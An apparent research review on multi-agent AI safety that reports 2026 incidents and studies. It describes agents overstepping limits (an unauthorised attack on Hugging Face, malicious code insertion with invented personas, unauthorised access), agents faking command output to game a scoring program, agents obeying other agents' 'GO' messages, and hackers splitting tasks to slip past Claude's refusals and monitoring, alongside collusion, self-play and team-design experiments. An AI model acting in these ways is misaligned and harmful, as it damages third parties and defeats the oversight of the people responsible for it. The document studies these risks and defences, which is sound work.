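Most of these agents seem to have joined because they hoped to pass their own tests, and only a minority mentioned assignments or helping others. The table has no category for agents that used their peers' conduct as an excuse, so it does not show how common that was. The counts are also rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did the classification, and METR did not have time to check it closely. METR's investigators found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading.

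More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined in. This could reflect strong peer pressure, but the figure would be the same without any if 90% of such agents would have attacked alone once someone gave them the means. The figure also leaves out agents that saw the board and left early. As Anderson argues, agents mostly found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

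To measure peer influence, researchers would have to give some agents the same information without any sign that other agents were acting on it. The agent that stopped and then obeyed the "GO" message comes closest to this comparison, because its reasoning changed after the message arrived. But this is only one case, and the agent might have found another reason to continue without the message.

### Where the behaviour came from

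OpenAI traces the unauthorised communication to multi-agent training, in which its models learn to exchange information with subagents through an official tool. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised their own channel. OpenAI believes that the agents first generalised this behaviour from use of the official tool, and that training then reinforced it.

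Training could reinforce communication even if no one rewards it directly. If an agent succeeds because a note led it to a missing file, the update makes it more likely to look for notes, just as it would reinforce a successful lie in the haggling example.

OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication over one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This suggests that the tendency already existed when the run began and that the run made it more harmful. However, a growing collection of notes could produce the same rise, because later agents would have more to find and answer even if their weights had not changed.

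There is weaker evidence that subagent training contributed to the agents' deference to each other, though Anderson says OpenAI partly blames it for this too. OpenAI itself cites the training to explain why agents communicated, and separately acknowledges that the agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the origins of the behaviour. The suggestion is plausible, since many agents on the board accepted work from a coordinator, as subagents do. Nobody has published a comparison of models with and without this training.

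Agents clearly picked up other habits from one another during the incident. METR traced the invention of mailboxes, separate places on the board for messages to a particular agent. The first agent to make one, on 9 July, never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list had become too long. Several hours after that, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. This is direct evidence of in-context adaptation, because the agent was copying something it had just seen. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes.

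The return of the board itself is harder to classify. OpenAI trained the main model while the first board was in use, so the model may have learned the idea of leaving messages on the service before the July test began. But agents that share a service and get stuck might also think of it on their own, as the agent with the missing file did in May. Training probably made the idea more likely to occur to agents, and they then learned how to use the board by reading it.

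Researchers could separate these explanations better by giving the same impossible tasks and a shared folder to versions of a model from before and after its multi-agent training. If both versions left notes for other agents, subagent training could not be the whole cause. Researchers could not have run this experiment on the main model during METR's investigation, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR's investigators could not query it and relied on about 1,300 records of what copies of it and of GPT-5.6 Sol had done.

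Those records are not entirely reliable. Agents faked the output of a command in at least 96 of them, mostly in small and obvious tests of a method for deceiving the scoring program. METR saw no sign that agents had altered the records on a larger scale, but could not rule it out.

### Mythos 5 and the accounts left for others

A second case involved a different developer's model. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models the same kind of cybersecurity challenge. The models had open internet access, and their developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, describes unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

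| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

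The agents also made contact across runs that AISI was assessing independently. One left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. According to Anderson, the agents that coordinated in this way were copies of Mythos 5.

Because of this contact, the rates in the table are unreliable even for the test itself. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs, but most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If something one agent left behind leads three later agents into misconduct, four runs go wrong partly for the same reason. Runs are separate evidence only if the agents in them cannot influence each other, and AISI had not expected such influence.

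AISI directly observed the offer and the reuse of the accounts, but analysis so far is mixed on whether the agents thought they were dealing with real people or characters in a test. A misconfigured prompt led some agents to believe, wrongly, that the challenge could not be solved within its rules. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but the misconfiguration cannot fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

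Because models from two companies behaved similarly, a peculiarity of OpenAI's training is less likely to be the full explanation. Subagent training could still explain the behaviour, since Anthropic may also use it. Anderson points out that a habit that comes from one kind of training is less worrying than a general strategy that models discover whenever developers train them to complete difficult tasks. In the AISI case, the later agents clearly picked up the accounts from an earlier one, but AISI's description doesn't show where the first agent got the idea of recruiting others.

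### Groups that people direct, and ordinary deployments

A group of agents can also do harm while following its instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the hackers had one Claude agent divide the work into harmless-looking parts and other Claude agents carry them out, which got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The agents did not need to conspire or even know about each other's work. People set up this division of labour, so the case is not evidence that agents tend to form such groups themselves. It does show that narrow tasks can be dangerous outside simulations, as they were in the simulated consulting firm described earlier.

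The OpenAI and AISI incidents both happened during tests of hacking ability, without the protections that customers' agents normally have. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the board. The incidents therefore show what capable agents can do when they are stuck, persistent and lightly supervised, but not how often a company's ordinary agents would do it.

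Evidence suggests that problems are milder in less extreme settings, such as Moltbook and Anthropic's theorem-proving teams. Like the failures of the machine those teams shared, the outage at OpenAI on 4 July was partly due to overuse. The agents had taken control of the service without permission, but it failed because they used it so heavily, which cut them off from the board they relied on.

### Later investigations

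Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays press reports that the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in the autumn, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concern the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

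Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these events. Some argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

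Such an investigation could reveal facts the companies have not disclosed, but it may not explain why the agents cooperated. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered issues such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring how models are used. She did not mention how the companies train their agents to work together.

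## Safeguards and how far they have been tested

Companies that break the EU's AI Act face fines. Researchers have tested safeguards that act on the agents more directly, by penalising bad conduct as it happens, training agents differently, or arranging teams so that one bad member can do little damage.

### Rules with penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether agents stop colluding when told to, or only when collusion costs them money. They used the market of Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can each make two products and may collude by taking one each. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each of three conditions:

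- With no rules, the agents simply had instructions to maximise long-run profit.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned coordinating output, dividing the market by product and holding back production. It warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that broke the rules.
- With enforced rules, a program watched for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating each product. It gave a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension of, for example, five rounds. Firms that went back to making both products could regain good standing.

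The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market compared with the Nash equilibrium, and called a score of 4 severe collusion.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 40 under the prohibition, a difference that could easily be chance. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the average score even rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the average score in all six pairings.

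Penalties work by changing what collusion is worth. Suppose a firm earns π_C per round by colluding and π_N by competing, and that a colluding firm pays a penalty S with probability p. A purely selfish firm then has no reason to collude if

pS ≥ π_C − π_N.

The formulas for this market give each firm 1,800 a round if the two divide the market perfectly and 1,444 if they compete, so collusion gains each firm 356. A fine of 35% of the 1,800, or 630, deters a firm only if the program catches it colluding in at least 57% of rounds. A fine of 75%, or 1,350, deters it if the program catches it in 26% of rounds. Fines deter much less when detection is delayed. If the program needs five rounds to notice, each firm has already gained 1,780, so even a fine of 1,350 that is certain to be imposed is too small.

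False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a firm that may be fined anyway has less reason to compete. If competing firms are fined with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ π_C − π_N. With a fine of 1,350 and p at 40%, the left side is 405 when q is 10%, which is enough, but falls to 270 when q is 20%, which is not.

The agents rarely behaved well from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. These seem mostly to have made firms change course after the program caught them.

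The drop from 50% to 5.6% probably overstates how much buyers would benefit. The program checked for the same things that determined the score, and it sent firms notices to "diversify across commodities". A firm could lower its score by making some of each product, without competing any harder. The score is also a weak indicator of profits. Without rules, the two firms together earned about 27.6 times the equilibrium profit for one round. If all runs lasted at least 25 rounds, as one did, their profits were at most about 11% above equilibrium, whereas a perfect division would have raised them by 25%. The study also did not test notices without fines, so repeated feedback may explain part of the improvement.

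Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested one written prohibition on three models, which is too narrow a basis for their conclusion that such prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure". The prohibition also gave each firm conflicting instructions, to maximise its own profit but not to specialise in the product it could make more cheaply. In the pricing experiments of Keppo and colleagues, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5-mini's prices from above the monopoly level to nearly cost. Prohibitions can therefore change behaviour a great deal, but a company can't assume that a particular one will work unless it has tested it.

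### Training attackers and defenders together

Safety training usually treats the user as a fixed part of the environment. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Natasha Jaques argues that this is a mistake because users adapt to the model and look for its weaknesses. Developers typically collect attacks on a finished model and then train it to resist them, but by then attackers may be using different ones.

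In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang, Jaques and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model to attack and defend at the same time. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to provoke the wrong reaction, and as the defender, it answers. A separate judge model then decides which role won. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

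In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and only 5% more refusals. The 95% figure is close to a best case and matches a test of Llama 3.1 8B with plainly worded harmful requests, where harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On a test with disguised requests, they fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, a large improvement that still leaves many failures. Averaged over all the tests of harmful requests, the four ordinary models improved by 33% to 45%.

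The figure for refusals seems to come from the same Llama model. When harmless requests looked suspicious, the share it helped with fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, a drop of about 5%. The share it failed to help with therefore quadrupled, from 1.6% to 6.4%.

To test how much an adapting opponent mattered, the researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed set of attacks. On the disguised requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed attacks and to 37.2% with joint training. Training against fixed attacks therefore achieved nearly two-thirds of the reduction seen with joint training, and on some other tests the two methods did about equally well. Joint training had a clearer effect on the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% after joint training.

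The word "provably" in the talk's title refers to a short theorem. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, and any safe answer, including a refusal, scores at least 0. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to even one request, the attacker could send that request every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two could not be at a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, every answer must therefore be safe.

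The proof is sound, but it does not establish that training will reach an equilibrium, and the remaining failures suggest that it did not. "Safe" also means only that the judge model accepts a response as safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and address the second by showing that the models also improved on tests with different judges. In one of those tests, which used attacks spread over several messages, the success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only from 88% to 80%.

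The theorem also depends on the game being zero-sum. Two companies' agents usually have some interests in common, and one may offer the other a deal that benefits both at their customers' expense. A model that has practised only against an opponent with no shared interests has not learned to refuse such a deal. Advantage Alignment and training with varied partners address the question of when to cooperate more directly, but researchers have tried them only with small models in simple games.

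### Teams that survive a bad member

A developer who controls a whole team of agents can also change how the team works. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) automates this as a game between a designer and an attacker. The designer, GPT-5.1, decides which agents the team has, what tools each one gets and who may message whom. The attacker, Qwen3 32B, takes over one agent by rewriting its instructions and makes 25 attempts to cause as much harm as it can. The designer receives the five most damaging attacks and revises the team. After several rounds, the software keeps the design with the highest combined score for safety under attack and quality of work when not under attack.

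The researchers started from teams that already had common protections, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. A judge model rated safety from 1 to 5:

| Team's task | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, attacked | Final design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistance | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Writing financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
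| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

One bad agent could do serious damage to the starting teams. Attackers sent away large amounts of money and deleted all the files on a user's computer. In many of the improved teams, every action needed one agent to request it, another to draft it and a third to approve it. Agents also watched one another and tried to repair damage, for example by apologising to people who had received spam. These changes reduced the quality of the teams' work only slightly, and some teams did better than before.

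Most of the designs also held up when the attacker controlled up to three agents, although the designer had prepared for only one. When the attacker controlled more than three, it often had a majority and safety fell steeply. When the designer prepared for three attacker-controlled agents from the beginning, the personal assistant's quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5, with only a small gain in safety.

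The designs helped less consistently against prompt injection through the team's tools. The attacks' success rate fell from 21% to under 1% for the travel team and from 46% to 24% for the personal assistant, but stayed at about 10% for the coding team.

The attacker in these experiments was a weaker model than the designer, because stronger models refused the role. A more capable attacker, or one allowed more than 25 attempts, might find ways around the approvals. Requiring approval from three agents also protects a team much less if they all run the same model, as they did here, because an argument that fools one may fool all three. The method also requires control of the whole team, so a company can use it on its own agents but not on a competitor's.

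### What to test before release

When Anderson counted the multi-agent tests in laboratories' safety documents on 26 August 2026, the documents described how some models ran a vending business against rivals but contained almost nothing about how they would behave in a large group. The count may no longer be accurate, because models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have been released since. Anderson argues that testing one agent might reveal the same bad tendencies as testing a group, but cannot show how a group would develop or what it could do. He also cites work by Makins and others in which monitoring each agent separately failed to catch harmful tasks that someone had split among several agents.

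More simulations of familiar dilemmas may not fill this gap. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* raises four objections to them:

- Simple games differ too much from real situations, while in complicated ones it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from a clever one.
- Models react strongly to wording and have read about the famous games.
- An agent may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, which could reassure people falsely.
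- Models may recognise that they are in a test.

The proposal is to measure the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to cooperate, and to study separately how each property affects groups. It lists more than twenty properties in five clusters: an agent's motives, its understanding of itself and others, its communication and commitments, its attitude to norms, and its strategic skill. For example, a tester could check in many unrelated tasks whether an agent keeps a promise that has come to work against its interests. Other researchers could then test whether groups of agents that keep their promises avoid price wars, form cartels, or do both. The list doesn't label properties as good or bad, because that depends on the situation and on the agent's other properties.

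Later experiments support the objection about wording. GPT-5 Nano, for example, cooperated far more often in a study that used stories than in one that used abstract games. The objection about incompetence is now somewhat weaker, because newer agents pursue goals much more persistently, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

But the same evidence is also a problem for the proposal. If a model's cooperativeness changes this much with the setting, its honesty or trustworthiness may change too, and a score for either would be a poor guide to new situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and that leaving out or misdefining an important property could undermine the analysis. It suggests using simulations to check predictions. A good test of the whole idea would be to measure the properties of several models, predict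 which pairs will collude or fight, and then run those pairs. So far, the proposal is a research plan without results of this kind.

### Official guidance and research money

Governments have started to mention multi-agent risks, mostly in voluntary guidance. In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for companies that deploy agents. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added good practices and case studies, some of which concern multi-agent systems and agents from other suppliers. Case studies can show how organisations applied the guidance, but not whether it prevented harm.

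Singapore also hosted an international meeting that month, where researchers, AI developers and government institutes discussed shared priorities for safety research. The resulting principles for managing agents cover the stability of systems with many agents, which the participants regarded as one of the areas where good practice still needed research.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, recommends that governments and companies give agents standard identities, test how agents behave with other systems, monitor them continuously, report incidents, and use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward good conduct.

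Other penalties depend on identities. If an agent can open a new account for $100, its owner will never pay a fine of more than $100 to keep the old one. If collusion gains a firm $356 a round and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty has to be at least $712 to deter it. A fine will therefore deter the firm only if a new account costs at least that much or the authorities can trace the agent to its owner.

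Research funding is modest compared with the problem. On 11 June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in total for research proposals, in a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org. The call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control whole populations of agents.

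The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that its funding call is for problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve. A company has good reason to make its own agents work together, but less reason to pay for research on how they affect everyone else's. Each project can receive up to $1 million and last one or two years. The full sum would pay for ten projects at that maximum, or about 33 at $300,000. Applications closed on 8 August and decisions were due in the autumn, so most results will not appear before 2027 or 2028, and the agents will probably be very different by then.

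### Better agents, better practice or better rules

Researchers disagree about which kind of safeguard deserves the most effort. One argument for concentrating on individual agents is that an agent takes its values everywhere, including into private channels that no regulator can see. Claude Opus 5.5 kept rejecting collusion in Vending-Bench Arena, although nobody was enforcing any rules. A selfish agent would have refused only if it expected a large enough penalty. Some group problems have also shrunk as models improved. Mythos 5 agents nearly always ended their conflicts with a truce, and most of the ethical gap found in organisations built on Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in those built on Opus 4.5. However, better values do not solve every coordination problem, and each developer can improve only its own models.

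Supporters of multi-agent training point out that other people's agents will adapt. In the experiments of Piche and colleagues, a small model learned with few resources to exploit a commercial one. A helpful agent that has never practised against such an opponent is an easy target, and training on a fixed list of known tricks will always be somewhat out of date. The difficulty is choosing the rewards, since agents trained for their own profit became greedy or dishonest. Anderson warns that adding a model to detect bad behaviour will not fix this, because as long as the behaviour still earns more reward, training will also favour subtler versions that the added model misses.

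In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach (2026) uses a story about a hundred fishing boats to argue for institutions. A radio warning reports whales, and ninety boats turn back. The other ten return with a full catch, so fewer captains will heed the next warning. Making the ninety captains more conscientious would not stop the ten, who gain by ignoring the warning. A fine larger than the value of the catch would remove that advantage, regardless of who built the boats or what their captains believe. Institutions can also change their rules quickly, without retraining any model. Bariach accepts that training safe agents remains essential, and that having more of them would probably make the whole environment safer.

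But institutions need someone with the power to enforce the rules and enough information to do so fairly. The program in the market experiment had data on every firm's output in every round and a benchmark for how a competitive market should behave. A real authority would rarely have that much information, and agents that communicate privately could coordinate to stay just below its enforcement thresholds.

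These approaches can support one another. Honest agents could report a cartel, which would raise the chance of detection and allow smaller fines. Enforcing rules would reduce what honest agents lose by competing with dishonest ones.

### Resisting rivals while accepting correction

Building a single agent with all the qualities people want is harder. Suppose an agent that sells goods online receives a message telling it to stop cutting its prices. If the message comes from its owner, the agent should obey. If it comes from a rival posing as the owner, obeying would be a costly mistake. If a rival openly offers to stop cutting its own prices in return, accepting would be collusion.

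Training that makes an agent ignore manipulation may also make it ignore legitimate correction. Anderson expects that pressure to resist exploitation could make agents more attached to their current goals and therefore less corrigible. The opposite problem arose at OpenAI, where agents accepted goals from other agents too readily.

An agent can avoid part of this conflict by treating different kinds of requests differently. Suppose that out of every 100 orders to stop working, 80 come from the owner and 20 from impostors. Obeying a false order loses $50 in sales, while ignoring a real one causes $1,000 of damage. Always obeying costs $1,000 in total and never obeying costs $80,000, so the agent should stop whenever anyone plausible tells it to. For orders to send money, obeying a false one might lose $1,000 and refusing a real one $50. With the same mix of orders, obeying them all would lose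 $20,000, while refusing them all would lose $4,000. The agent can therefore obey orders to stop while refusing orders to send money. Rivals may respond by sending more false orders to stop, but with these costs obeying remains the better policy until there are 20 false orders for each real one.

Verified identities would help the agent recognise its owner, but the agent must also know what each sender may decide. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face signed their messages. A valid signature could prove which agent had written "GO", but not that that agent had authority to approve an attack.

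An agent that obeys its owner perfectly and sees through every trick may still join a cartel if that is the most profitable option for its owner. Reciprocating protects an agent from exploitation, but it also helps keep a cartel together. To refuse to collude, an agent has to give weight to customers who are not part of the conversation, or expect a penalty for harming them.

Developers should therefore measure all three qualities in the same model whenever they change its training. After Anthropic removed one training component, Claude Opus 4.8 became more honest but easier to cheat. A test of honesty alone would have shown only the improvement.
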